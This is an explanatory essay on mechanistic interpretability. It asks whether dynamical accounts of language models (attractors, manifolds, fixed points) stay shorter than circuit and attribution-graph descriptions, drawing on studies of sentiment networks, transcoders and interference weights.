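# Whether dynamical descriptions of language models face the same combinatorial scaling as circuits

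## What are the two kinds of description, and what would it mean for one to scale?

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a great deal of text, to predict what comes next. Its developers design the training process, but nobody writes the resulting computation, which is encoded in billions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what that computation is. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the job into breaking the network into simpler parts, describing what the parts do and how they interact, and testing whether the description is right. The choice of parts matters a lot. Individual neurons are the obvious candidates, but many of them respond to several unrelated things.

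Much of the field describes a network in terms of circuits, small sets of parts that together carry out a behaviour. Other work, borrowing from physics and neuroscience, describes how the network's internal state moves, including where it settles and which curves and surfaces it travels along. Some researchers hope that this second kind of description will stay short where lists of circuits become unmanageably long. Whether it does depends partly on what "short" means, which is easier to define once the technical details have been laid out.

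### How the networks process text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A recurrent network takes the tokens one at a time. It keeps a single vector, the hidden state, and at each step combines it with the new token to get the next hidden state:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here h(t) is the hidden state after t tokens, x(t) is the vector for the incoming token, and F is the update rule, which is the same at every step. Everything the network retains from the first hundred words of a film review has to fit in the hidden state, which is a single vector.

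A transformer, the design behind today's well-known language models, has no such running summary. It keeps a vector for every token in the text so far and passes them all through a stack of layers. The vector at each position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds an update to it:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f<sub>ℓ</sub>(h(ℓ))

where ℓ counts layers and f<sub>ℓ</sub> is the computation in layer ℓ, with its own weights. Part of that computation is attention, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones. The rest is a block of ordinary neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, examined, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every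 token in its vocabulary. A sampler picks one, appends it to the text, and the whole stack runs again.

### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

The circuits programme dates from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which proposed studying a vision network connection by connection. Its basic unit is the feature, a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of neurons, sometimes just one) that stands for a recognisable property, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections among them. In one circuit, a car-detecting neuron in a middle layer takes input from features for windows and wheels, and it responds when the windows are at the top of its patch of the image and the wheels are at the bottom. Anyone who knows what the input features stand for can read this arrangement off the weights.

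Olah and colleagues acknowledged that a claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about how the whole model behaves. They could only hope that, with enough effort, people could break claims about whole models down into claims about circuits.

Circuits in language models can have many more parts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about a hundred MLP neurons to control a model's choice between "is" and "are" on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

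An attribution graph is a diagram of this kind for a single prompt, so each prompt needs its own graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduces its graphs with an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. The prompt gives the full name, an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote the first letter of each word in the right position, and these feed into the output. The nodes are the features active on that prompt, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs, and error terms for activity the features don't capture. Each edge measures how much one node directly contributed to another. The method holds the attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved.

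### States, attractors and manifolds

The other vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of anything that changes by a rule. The state is the list of all the numbers the system carries from one step to the next. Successive states form a trajectory. A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged or nearly unchanged. It is an attractor if nearby states move towards it. An attractor can also be a larger set of states, such as a closed loop or a line of fixed points. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports such a line in networks that classify reviews as favourable or not. A saddle point is a fixed point that nearby states move towards along most directions and away from along a few. Saddles tend to sit between attractors, where a small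 change in the state determines which one it reaches.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned these ideas into a method for reverse-engineering trained recurrent networks. They defined q as half the squared speed of the state. Because q is zero only at fixed points and small wherever the state barely moves, a computer can search for fixed points by minimising q from many starting states. Near a fixed point, a complicated update rule behaves almost like a linear one, which is easy to analyse. One can work out which directions are stable, and then piece together how the state moves from one region to another.

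Their clearest example is a memory task called the 3-bit flip-flop. A network of 1,000 units has three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally delivers a brief pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold the sign of the latest pulse regardless of the other two inputs. Sussillo and Barak started their search from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. To check that the saddles mattered, they took one transition between memories and varied the strength of the pulse that triggers it. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle and finally crossed over to the new memory. All 26 points can be drawn in three dimensions, although the state has 1,000 and the pulses briefly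 push it in other directions.

That drawing works because the states a network visits usually fill very little of the space available to them. They lie on or near a manifold, which is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is how many numbers it takes to locate a point on it, and its embedding dimension is how many linear directions it spans. A coiled spring has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point, and an embedding dimension of 3, because the coil does not fit in a plane. Straightening the wire reduces the embedding dimension to 1 without changing the intrinsic dimension.

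In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) suggest that the intrinsic dimension reflects what information a population of neurons encodes, and the embedding dimension reflects how the population processes it. For example, some cells in the mouse brain track which way the animal's head is pointing. Their activity lies on a ring with intrinsic dimension 1, because a single angle gives the position on it, but the ring twists through many more directions than one. Researchers measure the embedding dimension by counting the directions needed to capture a chosen share of the variance in the data, often 80%, and a higher share gives a larger number. Language models have such curves too. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found one for the number of characters in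 a line of text, with intrinsic dimension 1, in a six-dimensional subspace.

The head's direction and the character count are task variables, the quantities a network must track to do its task. In the flip-flop, the task variables are the three bits.

### What is it that moves?

A dynamical description needs a state and a rule that repeatedly updates it. Language models have more than one candidate for each, and papers about "the dynamics" of a model can mean quite different things.

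The textbook case is a recurrent network, where the state is the hidden state, which changes from token to token. The same rule applies at every step, however many tokens there are, so it makes sense to ask where the state would eventually settle. But each new word also pushes the state, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for fixed points with the input set to zero and treated the words as pushes away from them.

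In a transformer, the state can be the residual stream, with layers treated as time steps. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) and *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) both take this view, and the latter fits a linear rule to the layer-to-layer changes for each topic of text. The theory fits transformers more loosely, though. Fernando and Guitchounts, who favour the approach, acknowledge that transformers lack the built-in evolution over time that recurrent networks have. Farid's *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that every layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at each step, and that the process stops after somewhere between 6 and about 100 layers. Strictly speaking, an attractor describes where a system ends up in the long run, so researchers have to use finite-time versions of the idea for a forward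 pass.

The third candidate is the text itself. During generation the model's output becomes part of its next input, so one can treat the whole context as the state and the sampling of a token as the rule. A model stuck repeating the same phrase is then in something like an attractor. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea on a larger scale by having a model paraphrase a passage, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on. This can settle into a cycle of two alternating versions. Farid cautions that in token-by-token generation the context grows with every token and never returns to an earlier state, so "loop" and "attractor" have to refer to the most recent stretch of text.

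(Farid also counts training, in which the weights themselves change. That bears on how a model comes about more than on how a finished one works.)

These processes are nested, since producing one token takes a full pass through the layers, but an attractor in one is not evidence of an attractor in another. For example, a model can loop on a phrase without its residual stream settling across the layers.

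### Four things that "scaling" can mean

Someone who says that a description scales, or fails to, may mean any of four quantities. The flip-flop is a small enough example to show how much these quantities can differ.

Picturing the fixed points for three bits takes three dimensions of the state space. A fourth bit would require a fourth dimension if it behaved like the others.

The **number of distinct states or attractors** can scale combinatorially, which means it grows with the number of combinations of variables rather than the number of variables. Three bits have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and each needs its own attractor. A fourth bit would double that to 16, and ten bits would bring it to 1,024. This can happen even if the dimension grows by only one per bit.

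One measure of scaling is the **length of the written explanation**. The flip-flop can be described by listing its 8 attractors and the 24 transitions that flip a single bit, or by writing "three independent switches, each of which holds the sign of its last pulse". With ten switches, the sentence hardly gets longer, while the list grows to 1,024 attractors and 10,240 transitions. But the sentence is correct only if the switches are independent, which someone has to check. A low dimension doesn't guarantee a short explanation either, since a street map has only two dimensions but can contain thousands of streets. For circuits, the natural measure of length is the number of nodes and connections. Ameisen and colleagues report that an attribution graph for one prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, even after the less important parts are pruned.

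A short explanation can take more work to find than a long one, particularly if software can produce the long one automatically. Sussillo and Barak knew what the flip-flop network was supposed to do before they analyzed it, but researchers studying a language model aren't given a list of task variables. Gurnee and colleagues say that their geometric approach takes a lot of researcher time, and that it is straightforward for known continuous variables but hard to carry out for concepts that are difficult to place along a scale.

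### The hope and the objection

The hope is that a description in terms of states and manifolds will not grow combinatorially in length. Gurnee and colleagues write of a "complexity tax" because breaking a model into features leaves the researcher with many small pieces and interactions. A geometric description, where one exists, reduces this complexity. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, which studies the paths that text takes through a model's layers, is similarly optimistic and describes it as remarkable that the vast complexity of such models reduces to a much simpler form. A behaviour that depends on ten variables might need a separate circuit for a great many combinations of their values, while a dynamical account would describe the ten variables and the rules by which they change. Holding this hope does not require giving up on circuits, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) presents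 the two approaches as complementary.

The objection, which is older than language models, is that dynamical accounts look short because researchers have tried them on simple tasks. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, noted that animal experiments kept finding neural activity with far fewer dimensions than the number of neurons recorded, and argued that in many cases this was probably because the tasks were simple. *How the brain might work* (2017) likewise warns that the low-dimensional signals seen in the brain may be an artifact of overly simple tasks. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, points out that activity in the motor cortex looks higher-dimensional across a broad range of movements than during simple reaching. On this view, judging a review or counting the characters in a line is, for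 a language model, a simple task like reaching. Open-ended language involves many variables that affect one another, such as who is speaking, what they want, and what has already happened in the story. If the objection is right, dynamical accounts will be short for narrow tasks but will become as unmanageable as circuits for language in general.

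## Why do circuit descriptions grow so quickly?

Dynamical descriptions have an advantage in length only if circuit descriptions become unmanageably long. People who say they do may mean different problems, which need separate treatment. Finding the right circuit among all the possible ones may take too long. There may be too many circuits to list. Or the parts may affect one another in so many ways that even a complete list of the parts leaves out what they do together.

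### Finding a circuit

A circuit can include or exclude each connection in a network, so a network with E connections has 2<sup>E</sup> possible circuits. A network with 300 connections has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, and language models have billions of connections.

That number alone doesn't make the search hard, because an algorithm can sometimes skip nearly all the candidates. The number of possible routes across a city also grows very quickly with the size of the city, but a phone can still find the shortest one in a moment. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the circuit-finding problem almost certainly have no similar shortcut.

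The hardness results here are for networks made only of MLP layers, with a circuit defined as a set of neurons. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when every other neuron is off. The basic problem is to find a circuit that is sufficient on one given input and has no more than a given number of neurons. This problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves such problems in a time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. Finding a circuit that is sufficient on every possible input appears to be harder still. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

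An easier target is what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and includes one neuron whose removal is known to break the circuit. One way to find such a circuit is to switch off the neurons one after another, leaving each one off. The output is right at the start and wrong by the end, so at some point switching off a single neuron makes it wrong. The neurons still on just before that point form the circuit, but any number of the others in it may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think that some popular automated methods are good at finding circuits of this kind, which would explain why the circuits they find often contain superfluous parts.

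Even when a circuit is extremely hard to find, its description can be very short, since it might contain only five neurons. The whole network is trivially a sufficient circuit and takes no time to find. Hardness affects length only indirectly, because researchers who can't find the smallest circuit have to work with a bigger one. The hardness results also describe the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way.

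The results don't favour dynamical descriptions either, because Adolfi and colleagues did not study them. Sussillo and Barak's search for fixed points was also not guaranteed to find them all.

In practice, researchers have given up the guarantee of finding the smallest circuit, and the search now takes little compute. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) scored every connection in a fixed number of passes through the model, regardless of the model's size. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. Arora and colleagues get their scores from a single backward pass. So search is not the main reason that circuit descriptions of language models are so long, though it is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants a provably smallest circuit.

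### One graph per prompt

Attribution graphs show more directly why circuit descriptions get long. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training penalises poor imitation and many features being active at once, so only a small fraction of the features are active on any token. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token.

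Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks gives a "replacement model", which is only an approximation. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token on half of the test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues limited the test to prompts that the original got right without being very confident.) For any particular prompt, they therefore add error terms that make up the difference exactly. Along with the attention patterns, they freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream at the values these had on that prompt. After that, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear:

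A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activity of the source feature s, and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths from s to the target feature t. The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

This graph is far too big to read. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has 4,700 feature nodes, which form about 11 million pairs. So the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If A now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, then A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

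B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)<sup>−1</sup> − I

where I is the identity matrix. B gives each node's total influence on the output, direct and indirect, and the pruning drops nodes and edges with little influence. The default settings typically remove about nine nodes in ten and reduce the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the trade-off looked like this:

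| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features still in the graph. The rest comes from pruned nodes and error terms. A 27-node graph is small enough to take in at once, but it leaves out about two-fifths of that input.

The transcoders also fail to capture some of the model's computation. Their normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features. On one prompt, a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

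The graphs also leave out part of how attention works. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Showing this would mean adding pairs of features, one at each position, to graphs that are already long, and Ameisen and colleagues warn of a "quadratic explosion in complexity".

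Still, doubling the length of a prompt roughly doubles the number of active features and quadruples the number of possible edges, so growth within a single graph is not combinatorial. The number of prompts is the bigger problem. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from five organisations, describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it can't directly show how the model computes x + y. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, and a million ways to add three.

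Most graphs don't lead to a good explanation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried on Haiku. Even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, the overall picture usually becomes clear within one to two hours. At an hour each, the 10,000 sums would take a full-time researcher about five years.

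Ameisen and colleagues looked at all 10,000 sums together and found the same features recurring across them. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these problems. Some features in Haiku act as entries in a lookup table. One such feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

There is a neat argument for why such entries are necessary. Suppose that a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, and write f(x, y) for the total, measured from the threshold at which the feature becomes active. Then

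f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. But then at least one term on the right is positive too, and the feature is wrongly active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single step can't detect sums in general, so the network needs intermediate features for particular combinations.

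This is combinatorial growth inside a circuit. Two last digits have 10 × 10 = 100 combinations, and a third number would raise that to 1,000 if the network handled all three at once. Haiku limits this growth by computing the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths, so it doesn't need an entry for each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers.

The method may also create some of the lookup table. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point to evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. They report that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes, because their training rewards preserving information but not geometry. Where this happens, the circuit description is longer than the computation requires.

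### Parts that do different work in different contexts

The same feature can matter for different reasons on different prompts, so it is hard to shorten circuit descriptions by describing each feature once, listing its connections, and using that list for every prompt. When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one active feature responds to text about law and government in Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues note that only the Texas part of its meaning matters there, while the legal part might matter more on a question about Texan courts.

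The features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature covered only some of the prompts. The features also became more specific as the transcoder got larger. A larger transcoder reduces the error but makes the list of parts longer.

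The connections are harder still to summarise. A model has many more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so unrelated features have to share directions, and each picks up a little of what the others write. This sharing creates interference weights, which are useless or harmful connections that would not exist without it. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters.

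The model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and its residual stream is 256 numbers wide. The most direct route from an input token to a prediction goes through two matrices with 4,096 × 256 entries each, or about 2.1 million in total. Multiplying the matrices gives a separate weight for every pair of input and output tokens, or about 16.8 million weights (4,096 × 4,096). Turner and colleagues did the same for every route through the model, including those through each of its four attention heads, and got about 331 million of these "virtual weights", more than a hundred times the number of parameters they started with.

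Many of the virtual weights are noise, and some of the noise is large, so the largest weights are a poor guide to what the model has learned. For example, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which requires predicting "E" after "IN". But on the direct route, the largest weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

Turner and colleagues therefore scored each weight by how much it changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, but the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, made the predictions much worse. In a random sample, nearly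 half of the weights improved predictions on average, so a better filter probably wouldn't shorten the list much.

Even an accurate list of weights can also fail to explain the output. Turner and colleagues split the ACETYLCHOLINE prediction into the contributions of the direct path, attention and the MLP. The top token is "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. The model predicts "E" because it is the one continuation that all three rank fairly highly. Describing each path by its top token would therefore be accurate but would not explain the prediction.

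Attribution graphs avoid some of this trouble by describing one prompt at a time. Contributions within a graph add together because the method freezes everything that would make them interact. The frozen quantities change with the prompt, so each new prompt requires a new graph, and complexity that would have appeared as interactions appears as additional graphs.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of units causes this growth, since a model can look dense in one set of coordinates and sparse in another. They suggest that grouping tokens by language or part of speech, for example, might reveal a simpler computation. Dynamical descriptions rest on a similar hope, but the team hasn't found such coordinates, even for a model this small.

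### Shared parts and recurring algorithms

Several results show that models reuse parts across behaviours, which weakens the case against circuits. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues took the Dallas prompt, suppressed the features for Texas and activated the features for California that they had found on a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". It appears to use the same method for both states, finding the state and then its capital. One sentence describes that method, and a list of fifty separate circuits would obscure it. The researchers also found that Haiku uses its addition features in quite different contexts that require a sum.

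Single neurons are also reused. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that helps the model name a capital. In more than half of 50 questions of the Dallas type, varying this neuron's strength could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

Algorithms also recur across models. Tigges and colleagues studied the Pythia family, models of different sizes trained on the same data. One task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the circuit for this task, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others pass on that information, and a last group copies the name that wasn't repeated while reducing the probability of the one that was. Tigges and colleagues found broadly this algorithm in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads sometimes stopped performing their function during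 training, and others took over. Circuits for different tasks also shared some types of head.

Larger models, however, tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 across four tasks. This isn't evidence of combinatorial growth, because a correlation doesn't measure how fast circuits grow and larger models have more components to begin with. But it does show that the explanation can stay at three stages while the list of components that carry them out gets longer. Tigges and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple enough for small models and that harder tasks might allow a wider range of algorithms.

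Better choices of unit have made some circuits much smaller. Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they measured an MLP by the activations of its individual neurons, just before its final output, instead of by the output itself. With improved scoring, around 200 neurons accounted almost perfectly for subject–verb agreement. On the Dallas prompt, their method found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They still regard the full circuits as too large for a person to interpret easily. Including connections makes the descriptions considerably longer. On the agreement tasks, it took about 100,000 connections to get above 80% of the model's performance.

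Automation can take over some of the reading. The same team's *ADAG* (2026) traces a circuit, groups its parts and describes the groups without human help. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model, GPT-5 mini, descriptions of the features and asked it to group the features. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one. For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, the pipeline found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas.

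Patel and colleagues then tried it on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. Another language model rated the graphs and selected ten for people to examine, and two of those were interesting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active even though the text hadn't mentioned water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river. The labour of producing graphs is no longer much of an objection, but someone still has to work out what a thousand annotated graphs have in common. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure that researchers already knew about.

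### Does the argument from complexity spare dynamical accounts?

Some critics think better tools won't help. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, argue that large models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems by starting with their smallest parts. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and psychologists don't add up the contributions of individual neurons.

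Their strongest argument is that if a paragraph could capture what an advanced model does, it should have been possible to build a far smaller model in the first place. The model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long. An explanation can be shorter if it keeps only the main patterns, but then it loses the unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie.

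They also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task. Those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Such work now takes much less effort, but the weaker results on a new format are more worrying because they suggest that the explanation had left something out.

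Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons and learning to strengthen or suppress them. Dynamical accounts fit this advice fairly well, since they also describe collective activity. But a small set of rules can govern a very large state. Meteorology is a dynamical science with a few rules for how pressure, temperature and wind change, yet a forecast needs the values of those quantities at an enormous number of places.

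The compression argument applies equally to dynamical accounts and circuits. If a paragraph about attractors and manifolds determined everything a model would write, someone could rebuild the model from that paragraph. A short dynamical account of a large model must therefore leave a lot out, and a description of average trajectories can omit unusual cases as easily as a pruned graph can.

The argument is weaker against explanations of how a model performs a task than against descriptions of all the information it stores. A table of fifty state capitals takes fifty lines, but the procedure for looking one up takes one line, even if the table grows. Much of a model's size may be stored information of this kind. Circuit researchers can also use this distinction, as the three-stage account of the John-and-Mary task already does. To be shorter than a circuit description, a dynamical account would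 have to replace many such procedures with a few variables and still predict what the model does.

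## What does an attractor account of a text-reading network look like, and how does it grow?

The most detailed dynamical accounts of networks that read text date from 2019 and 2020. The networks had only a few hundred units, and they classified documents rather than generating text. These studies are still useful for seeing what an attractor account involves, because the researchers started with a single task variable and then widened the task step by step.

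Maheswaranathan and colleagues started with sentiment, training four designs of recurrent network on three collections of reviews to judge whether each review was favourable. Their main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps and discards, trained on Yelp reviews. The activity of its individual units over the course of a review looks disordered.

### Finding the line

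They ran 1,000 test reviews through the network, collected every hidden state and looked for the directions in which the states varied most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. When an untrained network was given the same reviews, its states spread over many more directions, so the concentration in a few directions came from training.

The state starts near the middle of this small space and drifts towards one end as the network reads a favourable review, or towards the other as it reads an unfavourable one. Words like "amazing" push it towards the favourable end, words like "horrible" towards the unfavourable end, and neutral words barely move it.

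What keeps the state in place between one telling word and the next? To find out, the researchers searched for fixed points by minimising

q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of units and F(h, 0) is the state that follows h when no word comes in. Apart from the constant in front, this is the q that Sussillo and Barak used. The search began from many states that the network had visited while reading, and it counted any point with q below 10<sup>−8</sup> as a fixed point. It found about 500.

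The network's 500 resting places lie along a single curve, which runs in the same direction as the readout, the set of weights that turns the final state into a verdict. The position along the curve therefore gives the network's verdict so far, and this one number replaces a list of 500 points that would explain little if they were unrelated. The state stays close to the curve during reading. When the researchers started the network from states it had visited and cut off the input, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps.

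### Reading the memory from the eigenvalues

For the curve to work as a running total, the state must stay put along its length and fall back quickly if something pushes it off to the side. Linearisation can test this. Very close to a fixed point, the update rule is approximately

Δh(t+1) = J<sub>rec</sub> Δh(t) + J<sub>inp</sub> x(t)

Here Δh is the displacement from the fixed point. The matrix J<sub>rec</sub> describes how a small change in the current state alters the next one, and J<sub>inp</sub> does the same for a change in the incoming word. Because the equation is linear, each word has its own separate effect, and the final displacement is the sum of these effects. A word x that the network read k tokens ago contributes

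Σ<sub>a</sub> λ<sub>a</sub><sup>k</sup> (ℓ<sub>a</sub> · J<sub>inp</sub> x) r<sub>a</sub>

Each term in this sum is a mode, a pattern of activity that fades at its own rate. The vector r<sub>a</sub> is the mode's direction in state space, and ℓ<sub>a</sub> determines how much of the word's push goes into it. The eigenvalue λ<sub>a</sub> multiplies the mode at every token, so a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.5 loses half its strength each time, while one with an eigenvalue of 1 never fades. The mode's time constant, τ = 1/|ln|λ<sub>a</sub>||, is the number of tokens it takes to shrink to about 37% of its size.

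In the Yelp network, the slowest mode has a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, or an eigenvalue of about 0.999. The next two have time constants of about 100 tokens each, and the others decay faster. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. By the end of such a review, the slowest mode retains about 84% of the first word's contribution to it, and the next two retain about 17%. A mode with a time constant of 10 tokens would retain practically nothing, so very few modes can preserve information from the start of a review to its end.

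Positive and negative words push strongly into the slowest mode with opposite signs, and neutral words hardly affect it. The mode's direction, r<sub>1</sub>, points along the curve of fixed points. In effect, the network gives each word a score and adds up the scores. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism in nearly every combination of network design and review collection.

Some newer sequence models make part of this analysis unnecessary. Farid points out that state-space models, which are recurrent models with an explicit linear rule for updating the state, have the eigenvalues of that rule among their parameters. A researcher can use these eigenvalues to tell how long a state lasts without first searching for fixed points.

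### How far to trust the line

At each token, the linear approximation predicts the network's next state well, with an error of about 10%. These errors accumulate over a whole review, so the linearised network classifies reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM, so linearity alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. The line attractor explains the network's method well, but a single linear version of the network can't replace the original.

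Researchers also disagree about what the line is. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) object that researchers choose the cut-off for a "slow" point by judgement, and that linear approximations hold near true fixed points but not near points that are merely slow. The choice of cut-off made little difference in the sentiment networks. The second objection is harder to answer, because a search with a cut-off accepts both true fixed points and slow ones.

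Their alternative describes the motion along the whole curve at once. They tried it on a network of 100 units that receives two signals, plus a cue about which one matters, and reports whether that signal is positive or negative. Earlier researchers had explained this kind of network with a line attractor. Marraffa and colleagues found that, for a given signal, one equation was enough to predict the network's choices:

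dη/dt = a<sub>1</sub>η + a<sub>2</sub>η² + a<sub>3</sub>η³ + a<sub>4</sub>η⁴ + a<sub>5</sub>η⁵

where η is the position along a curve and a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>5</sub> are constants. While the signal is on, the curve has a stable fixed point for each answer and an unstable one between them, which works like a watershed. Changing the signal moves the watershed, so that the usual starting states end up on the correct side. With the signal off, the supposed line of fixed points is a curve along which the state creeps towards a single fixed point. This corrects the older picture without making it any longer. They haven't applied the method to text, though.

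Finding an attractor also doesn't prove that training created it. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) applies fixed-point analysis to a recent recurrent image classifier, in which the fixed point moves at every step and the state follows one step behind. The fixed points attract nearby states even in an untrained copy of the network. For the sentiment networks, the evidence that training mattered is that the curve lines up with the readout and with the effects of positive and negative words.

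The most important limit is how little the task demands. A "bag of words" model ignores word order altogether and adds up one weight per word. Its test accuracy was close to that of the recurrent networks:

| Reviews | Bag of words | Best recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.37% | 95.84% |
| IMDB | 88.53% | 87.96% |
| Stanford Sentiment | 79.74% | 80.25% |

On the IMDB film reviews, a model that only adds up word scores beat all four recurrent designs. The description of the network as adding up word scores can be this short because that method very nearly solves the problem. This is what people who attribute the shortness of dynamical accounts to the simplicity of the tasks would expect.

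### What "not" adds to the account

On Yelp reviews, the better recurrent networks are around two percentage points more accurate than a running total can explain. A running total counts "not" and "bad" separately, so "bad" counts against the restaurant even in the phrase "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) showed that these networks depend on word order. When they shuffled the words in each review, their best network's accuracy fell by about 4%.

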